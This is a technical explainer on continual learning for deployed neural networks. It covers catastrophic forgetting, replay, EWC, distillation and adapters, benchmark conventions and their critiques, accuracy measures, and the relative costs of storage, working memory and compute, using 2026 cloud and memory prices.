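# Compute and Memory Limits in Continual Learning for Deployed Models

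## Continual learning and how forgetting is reduced

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrives over time and changes, while keeping what the model learned earlier. The models discussed here are neural networks, such as image classifiers and large language models. A neural network computes its output from its input through many arithmetic steps, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. The weights need updating after deployment because the data keeps changing, such as when a shop stocks new products, a camera moves from daylight to night, or users ask about recent events.

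Training a model only on new data is quick, but the model tends to lose much of what it could do before. Full retraining, which means training again on all old and new data together, avoids most of that loss, but the compute it needs grows with the whole history of the data. Even so, practitioners tend to retrain the entire network from scratch at intervals, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Continual learning methods aim to come close to the quality of full retraining with a fraction of the compute.

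### Why training on new data erases old skills

Training proceeds in small steps, each on a batch of examples. In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch through the network and gets predictions. A loss function then turns the gap between the predictions and the correct answers into a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the network from the loss and calculates, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. These numbers together form the gradient. Finally every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a network has already learned task A and now trains on task B, the step is

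$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the size of the step (the learning rate) and $L_B$ for the loss on task B. The loss on task A appears nowhere in it. A weight that mattered for A goes wherever B pushes it.

Catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting, is the loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data caused drastic losses. Researchers had hoped the losses would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on older tasks might mostly cancel out.

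In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) took a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene with 51.7% accuracy and trained it further on about 6,000 bird photographs to tell species apart. Its accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 points, to 43.3%. When they instead alternated between training on scenes and birds, the network lost only 1.5 points on scenes and did slightly better on birds. So the network had enough capacity for both tasks, and most of the loss came from the order of training. Alternating requires the old data, however, which in this case was about 1.6 million scene photographs.

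Large language models can forget more than this. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training the open-weight model Qwen3 on medical exam questions lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 32.5 points. But the size of the effect varies a lot. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), clinical language models given further training on medical text lost nothing on German tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and some improved slightly.

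An update has to balance stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, with plasticity, the ability to learn new knowledge. Li and Hoiem also tried the most stable option, freezing the scene network and training only a small new classifier on top of it. Scene accuracy stayed at 51.7%, but bird accuracy reached only 22.5%, against 35.8% when the whole network was trained. Lowering the learning rate is the obvious compromise. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that a lower rate on an ordinary schedule reduces forgetting in language models but leaves accuracy on the new task uncompetitive.

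More stability is not always better, either. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, point out that training on all past tasks assumes future tasks will resemble them. When the world changes permanently, a model that learns only from current data can make fewer errors over its lifetime. Their argument covers only performance on upcoming data, and they accept that retention is still the right standard where old knowledge matters for its own sake.

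### Four families of remedy

**Replay** means training on stored past examples together with new ones. The engineer mixes some examples from this store, called the buffer, into each batch, and the loss is the sum of the losses on the new and replayed data. This imitates the alternating training that worked for scenes and birds, and is identical to it if the buffer holds every past example. A modest amount of replay can be enough, because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it afterwards. Some methods train a second network to generate imitation past examples, which is hard to do well when the data is complex. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) describes replay as by far the most popular and successful family of methods. Replay adds computation, since every replayed example needs its own forward and backward pass.

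**Penalties on changing important weights** need no old examples during the update, only a record of the old weights and their importance. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

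Here $L_B(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $i$ indexes the weights. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of training on task A, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from that value. $F_i$ is an estimate of how much task A depends on weight $i$. The engineer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

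The stiffness comes from the diagonal of a matrix that statisticians call the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The importance of weight $i$ depends on how strongly the log of the probability $p$ that the model gives the label changes when the weight changes slightly. This sensitivity is squared and averaged over examples $x$ with labels $y$ from task A's data $D_A$. A small sample can be enough, as in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), where 200 images gave a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Measuring importance still matters. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to all weights equally, the network kept most of task A but could not learn task B properly.

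**Distillation** means training a model to match the outputs of its earlier version. Li and Hoiem's method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), begins by running each new image through the old network and recording the probabilities that come out for the old classes. Training then uses the new images with two targets at once, the correct new labels and the recorded old outputs:

$$L = L_{new} + \lambda_o L_{old}$$

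$L_{new}$ is the usual loss on the new labels, $L_{old}$ measures how far the network's outputs for the old classes have moved from the recorded ones, and $\lambda_o$ sets the balance. Before comparing the old outputs, the method flattens both sets of probabilities slightly so that the small ones count for more. On scenes and birds, this reduced the drop in accuracy on scenes from 8.4 points to 3.8 without using any old photographs, but lowered accuracy on birds by one point. The method relies on the new inputs being a reasonable substitute for the old ones. When the old task was recognizing objects in photographs and the new one was reading handwritten digits, accuracy on the old task fell by 7.3 points with distillation, compared with 0.1 when training alternated between both tasks.

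**Separate parameters for each task** remove the conflict between tasks. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz et al., 2016), each new task gets a new network, called a column. The older columns stay frozen, so performance on old tasks cannot degrade, and extra connections let the new column reuse their intermediate results. However, the model grows with every task, and choosing the right column requires knowing which task an input belongs to. Adapters add fewer weights. An adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of weights trained for a task or user while the main model stays fixed. Adapters fully prevent forgetting only if each task has its own. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a vision-language model trained with LoRA on one medical dataset and then on another lost over 50% of its performance on the first.

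Practical methods often mix the families. Dark Experience Replay, for instance, stores the old model's outputs alongside the buffered examples and distills on those.

### The settings in which researchers test methods

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends on what changes in the data and what the model must infer. In class-incremental learning, each stage adds new categories, and the model must choose among all the categories so far. A model that learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, has to tell a cat from a cow although it never trained on the two together. In domain-incremental learning, the categories stay the same but the inputs change, as when a driving system is used in snow for the first time. The easiest setting is task-incremental learning, where the model receives information at test time about which task each input belongs to.

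In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran the same methods in all three settings on Split MNIST, which groups the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and presents one pair at a time. When the task is known, the network only has to choose between the two digits in the pair. With new domains, it must decide whether a digit is the first or second of its pair without being told which pair it is. With new classes, it must choose among all ten digits. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on the last pair, averaged over all five pairs.

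| Method | Task known | New domains | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | cannot apply | cannot apply |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

With new classes, a network that handles only the last pair of digits scores near 20%, and EWC and distillation barely improve on that. The likely reason is that protecting the skill of telling 0 from 1 and then adding the skill of telling 2 from 3 never teaches a network to tell 1 from 2. Replay trains the network on both digits together. On harder images, even replay falls well short of training on everything together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, replay reached 37.6% with new classes, against 49.8% for training on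 everything together, even with a fifth of the training images in the buffer.

Settings also differ in how many times the model may train on the data. In the offline setting, all the data for a stage is available and the model can train on it many times. In the single-pass setting, often called online continual learning, the data arrives as a stream of small batches and the model trains on each batch once. Extra passes can increase forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a network with no protection against forgetting on 20 tasks made of rotated digits. Its average accuracy at the end was 53% with one pass per task but only 43% with five, because each task overwrote more of what the network had learned from earlier ones. When the data from all the tasks was shuffled together, increasing from one pass to five raised accuracy from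 83% to 89%.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. After the last task, $T$, the final accuracy on task $j$ is $R_{T,j}$. The average accuracy is the mean of these final accuracies, and backward transfer is the average change on each earlier task since the model learned it:

$$ACC = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} \qquad\qquad BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

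Strongly negative backward transfer means that the model has forgotten earlier tasks. A single "final accuracy" in a paper is usually the average across tasks at the end of training, but some papers also average over checkpoints during training, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

Average accuracy doesn't show how a method fails. In the scenes-and-birds example, unrestricted training ends with an average of about 39.6% and the frozen network with 37.1%, but the first network has forgotten scenes and the second never learned birds well. Measuring only forgetting can be just as misleading. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the language model BERT on a sequence of tasks. Full training forgot 19.9 points. LoRA forgot only 0.6, but it had learned less to begin with, and full training finished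 with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

For deployed models that learn while serving predictions, researchers often measure online accuracy, which is accuracy on the next unseen batch. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), the model predicts the labels of each new batch of images before the true labels arrive. The evaluator then scores the predictions, and the model trains on the batch only after that. Online accuracy after $t$ batches is the average of the $t$ scores.

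Online accuracy can be misleadingly high when neighboring examples in a stream share the same label. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built a "blind" classifier that repeats the last label without using the image. It scored 50% on a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, where random guessing would score about 0.01%, because neighboring photographs often show the same landmark. A network trained only on the most recent examples scored 82% online but about 5% on past data. They propose near-future accuracy, which tests the model on examples just far enough ahead in the stream that repeating recent labels no longer helps. Methods that retain old knowledge scored higher on this measure.

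### Computation, storage and working memory

Accuracy does not measure the resources an update uses. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. Forward and backward passes account for nearly all the FLOPs in training, so the count rises roughly in proportion to the number of examples processed. Counting FLOPs allows methods to be compared independently of hardware. For example, Ghunaim and colleagues rate a method that trains three copies of the model as using three times as much computation as simple replay.

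"Memory" can mean storage or working memory, and it is often unclear which one an author means. Storage is the disk or cloud space that holds data and model copies, and it is cheap per gigabyte. Working memory is on the GPU (the processor that does the training) or on the device, and it must hold the model and its training state during an update. The training state is larger than the weights because it includes the gradient, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass, and the optimizer's records. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) catalogs these components. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. A model with one billion weights at four bytes each therefore needs 4 GB for the weights, 4 GB for the gradient and 8 GB for Adam, or 16 GB before any intermediate results. A replay buffer of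 a million photographs at 100 KB each takes up 100 GB of storage, but an update loads only one batch into working memory at a time.

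## Why standard tests leave out compute and storage

Storing a large set of old photographs costs far less than training on them, yet most tests of continual learning limit how many photographs a method can store and not how much compute it can use. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is. They randomly selected 77 papers with words such as "incremental" or "forgetting" in the title from four major machine-learning conferences of 2022 and 2023. For each paper, they recorded what share of the training data the method could keep and how the researchers dealt with compute.

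In all but three papers, the researchers capped the number of stored examples, and most of the methods kept no raw examples. More than half of the papers do not mention compute use, and where researchers did compare it, they often put the comparison in an appendix. Verwimp and colleagues name only five papers in which researchers limited compute or tried to reduce it, including the real-time test by Ghunaim and colleagues.

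### Where the small buffer came from

Much of the convention goes back to *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov et al., 2017), which introduced an image-classification method and set three conditions for a class-incremental learner. The learner must train on a stream in which different classes appear at different times, be able to choose among all the classes seen so far at any moment, and keep its computation and memory bounded, or growing very slowly, as classes accumulate. The third condition rules out what the paper calls trivial algorithms, such as storing every example and retraining whenever new data arrives.

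The original definition limited compute as well as memory. iCaRL expressed the memory limit as a single number, $K$, the maximum number of images the buffer may hold. Once the model has seen $t$ classes, each class gets $K/t$ places. On CIFAR-100, $K$ was 2,000, or 4% of the 50,000 training images, which allows 200 images per class after the first ten classes but only 20 after all hundred. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, $K$ was 20,000, or again 20 images per class after all the classes.

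When new classes arrive, iCaRL combines replay with distillation by training on the new and stored images together, with the old network's outputs as targets for the old classes. It then picks images of each new class for the buffer, one at a time, so that the average of their features (the network's internal description of an image) stays close to the average for the whole class. When the buffer has to make room, iCaRL drops the images it picked last from each class. It assigns a new image to the class whose stored images have average features closest to the new image's features.

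A fixed buffer limits compute only loosely. One pass over the data covers the new images and at most $K$ old ones, but the researcher decides how many passes to make, and a method can do any amount of work on each image. Verwimp and colleagues also point out that a smaller buffer can reduce training compute but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Measuring the buffer by its number of images also doesn't show how much space it takes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 bytes, so 2,000 of them take up about 6 MB. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, 2,000 uncompressed images take up about 300 MB. The count also leaves out everything a method stores besides images, such as a copy of the old network for distillation. Rebuffi and colleagues listed both the $K$ images and the network's weights when they described iCaRL's memory use, but comparisons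 between methods usually matched only the number of images.

### The other conventions and their defense

Besides using a small buffer, researchers often test in the offline setting, with no limit on the number of passes over the data. They usually divide the classes into groups that do not overlap and give the method the boundaries between groups. They mostly use small datasets, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR.

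The clear boundaries matter because many methods rely on them to protect what the network has learned. At each boundary, they copy the network, choose images for the buffer or measure which weights are important. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, contrast this with a robot that moves around a living room, where it meets familiar objects again, comes across a few new ones and has to ask what they are, all in no particular order. They add that the usual measures of forgetting also stop working when the groups blur, because those measures are defined for one group at a time.

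There are good reasons for these conventions. If researchers could store everything and retrain at will, they would have no forgetting to study, so a cap on old data isolates the problem the field set out to solve. Small datasets reduce the computing needed for experiments, which lets people with limited computing resources take part and repeat each other's work. Some devices also have little storage, and engineers are sometimes not allowed to keep old data. *FETCH* (2024), which proposes compressing the buffer, cites licensing and privacy as reasons why saving raw images is not always feasible.

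Verwimp and colleagues accept the case for limiting storage on small devices but reject the arguments from cost and privacy in most other situations. They cite an estimate that storing ImageNet for a month costs 66 cents, while training one model on it costs about $500, enough to store the dataset for 63 years. They also point out that deleting an example from storage does not delete it from the model, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a trained network. If a court orders the removal of someone's data, the only reliable way to comply may be to retrain from scratch, in which case continual learning would not help.

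Privacy is also a poor justification for the storage limits in the usual tests. A rule that protects people's photographs is unlikely to allow 20 per class and forbid 500. Tests that forbid keeping any raw data are a fair model of such a rule, but most tests with a small buffer are not. Verwimp and colleagues examine five uses of continual learning, including correcting a model's mistakes, adapting it to a person and retraining it faster. Limited compute is important in all five, and often more important than limited storage.

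### A baseline that trains only on the buffer

Prabhu and colleagues built GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", a method so simple that it should have done badly. The sampler adds images to the buffer as they arrive and keeps the classes balanced. When the buffer is full and an image arrives from a class with fewer than its share of places, the image replaces a random one from the largest class. When someone needs predictions, the learner trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone, so nothing carries over from the previous network or from discarded images.

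The researchers then ran GDumb in the test set-ups that other teams had designed for their own methods, using the same training settings throughout and no tuning. The table compares GDumb's accuracy, in percent, with the best competing result in each of six set-ups. The two rows marked with an asterisk give accuracy averaged over checkpoints during training, and the others give accuracy at the end.

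| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 500 | 45.8 | 40.0 (MIR, selective replay) |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (MIR) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 stages, many passes* | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 (BiC, replay with a correction for bias) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then one at a time* | 1,000, growing to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 (PODNet, replay with distillation) |
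| CIFAR-100, task known, one pass | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 (simple replay) |
| TinyImageNet, task known, many passes | 9,000 | 57.3 | 56.0 (PackNet, separate weights per task) |

On CIFAR-10, GDumb trained a network on only a few hundred stored images, and it was more accurate than networks from methods that learned from the whole stream. When the researchers let the classes overlap in time and appear in unequal numbers, GDumb reached 45.8%, against 29.6% for the best method designed for that situation. By the end, the specialized methods had either forgotten what they learned from the rest of the stream or gained little from it.

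GDumb's result is weaker on harder problems. In iCaRL's own CIFAR-100 test, GDumb reached 24.1% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for iCaRL. Twenty images per class are probably too few to train a good network from scratch, while iCaRL trains on all 500 images of each class when the class first arrives. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) likewise criticizes GDumb for learning nothing directly from the stream, which makes it do poorly when storage is very small. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, halving the buffer to 4,500 images lowered GDumb's accuracy to 45.5%, below iCaRL's 48.6%, although this comparison is inexact because GDumb used a different network from its competitors.

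The single-pass rule also doesn't limit total compute. It exempts images in the buffer, so GDumb could train on them repeatedly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's GEM processes each new image once but solves an optimization problem before each weight update. In a timing test, GEM took 5,238 seconds, compared with 250 for EWC, 105 for training with no protection against forgetting, and 60 for GDumb, which ran on a slower GPU. GDumb's time covers only one training run at the end of the stream, however. A service that needs an up-to-date model after every batch would have to run the training again each time.

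### Settings tuned on the sequence that gives the score

Every continual learning method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually train through the whole sequence of tasks with many combinations of settings, then report the accuracy of the best one on that same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody can do this in deployment, because the later data doesn't exist when the first update runs. They also found that researchers in many studies had chosen their settings directly on the test data.

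Their alternative is to tune on one dataset and score on another. Both datasets are split into the same number of stages, with the same number of classes per stage, but the classes differ. In one experiment, they tuned each method on 100 ImageNet classes, then fixed the settings and trained and tested it on 100 others. For every method they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five orderings of the classes. The whole project took more than 8,000 experiments, which would have been hard to run on larger datasets.

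On the classes used for tuning, the methods improved roughly in order of publication, as the original papers suggested. On the new classes, the three most recent methods (FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO) fell well below methods from 2019 and 2020. BEEF's training failed for some random seeds because the loss stopped being a valid number. DER (dynamically expandable representation), an older method, did well on both sets of classes, but its network grows with every task. Methods that start from a pretrained network showed a similar pattern. EASE, the newest of them, often scored lower than its predecessor RanPAC, and in one comparison the oldest and simplest of the group had the best accuracy and used the fewest resources.

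These results suggest that some of the reported progress came from fitting the settings to the benchmark. The compute used for tuning also usually goes uncounted. Testing thirty combinations of settings on five orderings takes 150 complete runs through the sequence, for one method in one scenario. A method with more settings is likely to need more runs, and an engineer who adopts it has to complete them before the first real update. Even Cha and Cho's procedure gives methods a slight advantage, since it assumes that the engineer can guess how many stages there will be and how large they are.

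### Testing without the usual assumptions

In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 19 methods into one software library to separate differences between methods from differences in code. They repeated the original papers' experiments and came within two percentage points of the published accuracy for most methods. They then dropped three assumptions that they think make standard results look too good: that a method can pass over the data many times, that different kinds of stored information don't need to be measured on a common scale, and that classes arriving together resemble one another.

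They tested the first assumption by training each method in a single pass over the data, in batches of ten images. The table shows the final accuracy in percent for seven of the 19 methods.

| Method | Network at the start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | untrained | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| BiC | untrained | 27.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| iCaRL | untrained | 42.8 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
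| ER-ACE (replay with a modified loss) | untrained | 48.4 | 24.7 | 20.6 | 7.4 |
| L2P (learned prompts) | pretrained | 87.6 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 62.8 |
| RanPAC (fixed features, new classifier) | pretrained | 94.4 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 69.7 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL (adapters with a router) | pretrained | 89.2 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 86.6 |

Methods that start from an untrained network did very badly. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, EWC scored the same as a model that always gives the same answer. On the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, BiC scored 2.23%, not far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the networks having had too little training to fit the data.

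The single pass explains iCaRL's loss of accuracy well. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over checkpoints, was 63.7% when the library followed the original recipe with many passes, and 19.7% with one pass. The single pass is a weaker explanation for EWC, which scored only 11% at the end of CIFAR-100 even with many passes. EWC was already failing in the class-incremental setting, as it had on the handwritten digits, so its 10% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of the single pass's effect. Some of the other losses may also come from settings, because a learning rate that suits many passes can be a poor choice for one.

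The gap between the two halves of the table also comes largely from differences between the networks. L2P and RanPAC both keep a pretrained network frozen. L2P trains only prompts, small sets of numbers given to the network along with the image. Neither method has to learn general visual features from ten images at a time, because someone else has already trained the network on a very large collection of photographs. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a common source of pretraining data, so the network may already have been trained on many of the "new" classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gains of prompt-based methods may come more from the frozen network than from the prompts. A fair test of the methods themselves would run EWC and iCaRL on the same pretrained network, or compare L2P with a plain classifier on top of that network.

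Li and colleagues list OCM, a replay method, among the pretrained methods, but when they reproduced its published results, they used a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the transformers L2P and RanPAC use. In the single-pass test, OCM scored 20.0% on TinyImageNet and 2.1% on ImageNet-R, similar to the methods trained from scratch.

Several of the pretrained methods showed another weakness when Li and colleagues dropped the assumption about similar classes. They combined five datasets of photographs, clothing, digits, house numbers and letters. In one version each stage was a single dataset, and in the other they shuffled all the classes, so a stage might contain the digit 7 along with dogs and airplanes. After the shuffle, RanPAC's final accuracy fell from 87.1% to 58.0%, and L2P's fell by 17 points. Among the replay methods, iCaRL and ER-ACE barely changed (81.2% to 81.8% and 85.9%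 to 82.7%), but LUCIR and WA lost 17 and 12 points. MoE-Adapter4CL, which can route different kinds of images to different adapters, rose from 52.9% to 76.8%. A shop that adds phones and snacks on the same day has data more like the shuffled version, so rankings from the usual tests may not hold for it.

### One budget in megabytes

To compare methods that store different things, Li and colleagues convert everything to bytes: images, saved features, copies of old networks, added modules and prompts. Their worked example for iCaRL uses 2,000 CIFAR images and a small network of 472,756 weights, at four bytes per weight:

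$$\underbrace{2000 \times 3072}_{\text{images}} + \underbrace{472{,}756 \times 4}_{\text{old network}} + \underbrace{472{,}756 \times 4}_{\text{current network}} = 9{,}926{,}048 \text{ bytes}$$

Here the copy of the old network takes as much storage as 615 CIFAR images. Methods without a buffer also need storage. EWC keeps an old value and an importance score for every weight, which for this network takes 3.8 MB, or about 1,230 images.

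Li and colleagues then gave the methods different storage budgets and measured their final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.44% with roughly 100 MB, where WA reached only 82.28%. A buffer limit counted in images would not have shown how the two compare for the same total storage. However, 100 MB has room for the copy of the old network and about 32,000 images, nearly two thirds of the CIFAR-10 training set, so at that budget iCaRL is close to full retraining.

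Extra storage helped the pretrained methods much less. RanPAC reached 90.59% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On TinyImageNet, raising its budget from 16 MB to 439 MB improved accuracy only from 88.33% to 89.55%. Li and colleagues report that CODA-Prompt, a prompt-based method, did better than L2P on every dataset with less than 4% of the storage, and they put L2P at over 440 MB. The storage comparison is doubtful because their own worked example gives L2P a total of 0.49 MB.

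Li and colleagues define the budget as storage beyond the network itself, but the worked example for iCaRL includes the current network. This makes little difference with a 100 MB budget. With 4 MB, and assuming the same small network, iCaRL can keep about 690 images if the current network is excluded and about 70 if it is included.

Leaving the network out of the memory count also favors the pretrained methods. ViT-B/16, the transformer most of them use, has about 86 million weights, which take up roughly 340 MB. The entire CIFAR-100 training set takes up 154 MB. RanPAC's 16 MB is therefore in addition to a network more than twice the size of the training set, which replay methods are not allowed to store in full. Leaving the network out is reasonable for a company that already serves predictions from such a model, but not for a device that must make space to store it.

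## Working out which resource runs out first

Four things can limit an update to a deployed model: permission to keep old data, space to store it, working memory for the training step, and processor time before the next data arrives. Usually one runs out well before the others, and relaxing the other limits helps little. A team that can barely train on today's photographs, for example, will gain almost nothing from storing more old ones.

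Money is the usual way to compare them, and it mostly favors the view that computation is the scarce one.

### The price of storing against the price of training

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) compared the costs of storage and training for CLEAR, a benchmark of photographs ordered by date. At 2 cents per GB per month, storing the whole dataset on Google's cloud cost at most 6 cents a month (their appendix says 2 cents). One training run of about 300,000 weight updates cost around $100 on an A100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, rented at $3 an hour. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *Forget Forgetting*, using 2024 prices from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Eight A100s cost over $30 an hour, while 1 TB of storage cost less than $25 a month. They conclude that continual learning should aim to save GPU time.

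Both GPU prices are now too high. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 33% on A100 servers from June 2025. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed eight A100s at $11.80 an hour in the US for customers who reserve and pay in advance. At that rate, the CLEAR run of about 33 GPU-hours costs roughly $49.

The price of storage has hardly changed. In June 2026, the hourly rate in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* worked out to 2 cents per GB per month, or about $20.50 for 1 TB, the same as in 2023. The table shows how long each AWS server can run for the price of storing 1 TB for a month.

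| Eight GPUs of this type | Reserved price per hour, August 2026 | Running time that costs $20.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $11.80 | 104 minutes |
| H100 | $41.53 | 30 minutes |
| H200 | $47.76 | 26 minutes |
| B200 | $98.84 | 12 minutes |
| B300 | $112.32 | 11 minutes |

The B300 server costs more than nine times as much per hour as the A100 server, but its newer chips are much faster, so the price of a given amount of training differs by far less. AWS was due to revise these prices in October 2026.

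The CLEAR comparison makes storage look cheap, though, because it sets one month of storing a small dataset against one long training run. In Prabhu and colleagues' own experiments, the largest dataset took up 400 GB and cost about $10 a month to store, while the whole budgeted training run cost about $35. After four months, storage would have cost more than training. A set of landmark photographs cost $2 a month to store and $10 to train on. A team with a large archive and light, infrequent updates should therefore compare the cost of storage over the whole time it intends to keep the data with the cost of training over the same period.

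### What the memory-chip shortage changes

AI data centers have made memory chips scarce in 2026, and the effect on continual learning depends on whether a team rents or buys.

Renting GPUs has become more expensive while the price of basic cloud storage has stayed flat, which strengthens the case that compute is scarce. AWS raised its hourly price for eight reserved H100s by 32%, from $31.46 in March 2025 to $41.53 in August 2026. Its price for eight H200s rose from $34.61 to $39.80, as ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported, and later to $47.76. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius, a smaller provider, raised its rates for selected Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from October 1, and its memory prices by about 41%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Nvidia's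 biggest customers will pay over 15% more for AI servers from early 2027 because of memory prices.

Teams that own their hardware, or rent whole machines, face much steeper price increases for storage and RAM. *Grand prix* (Sayer, 2026) reported that the French provider OVHcloud raised the price of extra RAM for new servers by 127% and of extra disks by 89% in July. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found larger increases in shops, where 2 TB solid-state drives cost 137% more on average than a year earlier, and 32 GB kits of the current type of RAM 363% more. One 4 TB drive that Burke and colleagues bought for $390 in 2024 now costs $1,100.

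At $1,100 for a 4 TB drive, a buffer of a million 100 KB photographs uses $27.50 worth of storage, paid once. That is too little to make storage the limiting resource for a single server. For a company that builds 10,000 cameras with the same buffer in each, the total is $275,000. The parts for such devices are also getting more expensive. Prices of memory cards and flash drives have risen 124% on average since 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory cards and flash drives prices rocket 124% on average*.

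The shortage affects working memory most, because RAM prices have risen faster than drive prices. GPUs with more memory also cost more to rent. AWS offers two servers with eight A100s, one with 40 GB per GPU and one with 80 GB, and the larger costs $17.71 an hour, 50% more than the smaller. An engineer whose update doesn't quite fit on the smaller server pays the extra 50% for every hour of training, even if the training runs no faster.

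### The compute budget between two batches

Prices tell an engineer what more compute would cost, but not whether the present amount is enough. That depends on how fast the data arrives. Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, a method for learning from a stream on limited hardware, define the compute budget per batch as

$$F_{avail} = \frac{P\,b}{r}$$

where $P$ is the number of FLOPs per second that the device can spend on training, $b$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $r$ is the number of examples that arrive per second. Batches arrive every $b/r$ seconds, so the formula is just the time between batches multiplied by the speed of the device. If 16 images arrive per second in batches of 32, a batch comes every two seconds. A device that sustains 10 trillion FLOPs per second in training then has a budget of 20 trillion FLOPs per batch.

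Using a larger batch doesn't raise the compute budget per image, which stays at $P/r$ because the total budget and the number of images grow in proportion. Training rarely reaches the peak speed on a chip's data sheet, and if the same chip also serves predictions, training gets only the compute left over. Measuring the speed of a few hundred training steps while the system serves its normal traffic gives a better estimate of $P$ than the data sheet.

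A method that needs more compute than the budget allows falls behind. The ratio of the two, called the compute ratio, depends on how much compute the method uses, which the next section counts. For example, Twitter users post about 350,000 tweets a minute. Ghunaim and colleagues suppose that a model has to check every tweet for hate speech and misinformation while also learning from them, and that its training method is ten times slower than the stream. The model needs ten minutes to train on the first minute's tweets, and in the other nine minutes about 3.15 million more arrive (9 × 350,000).

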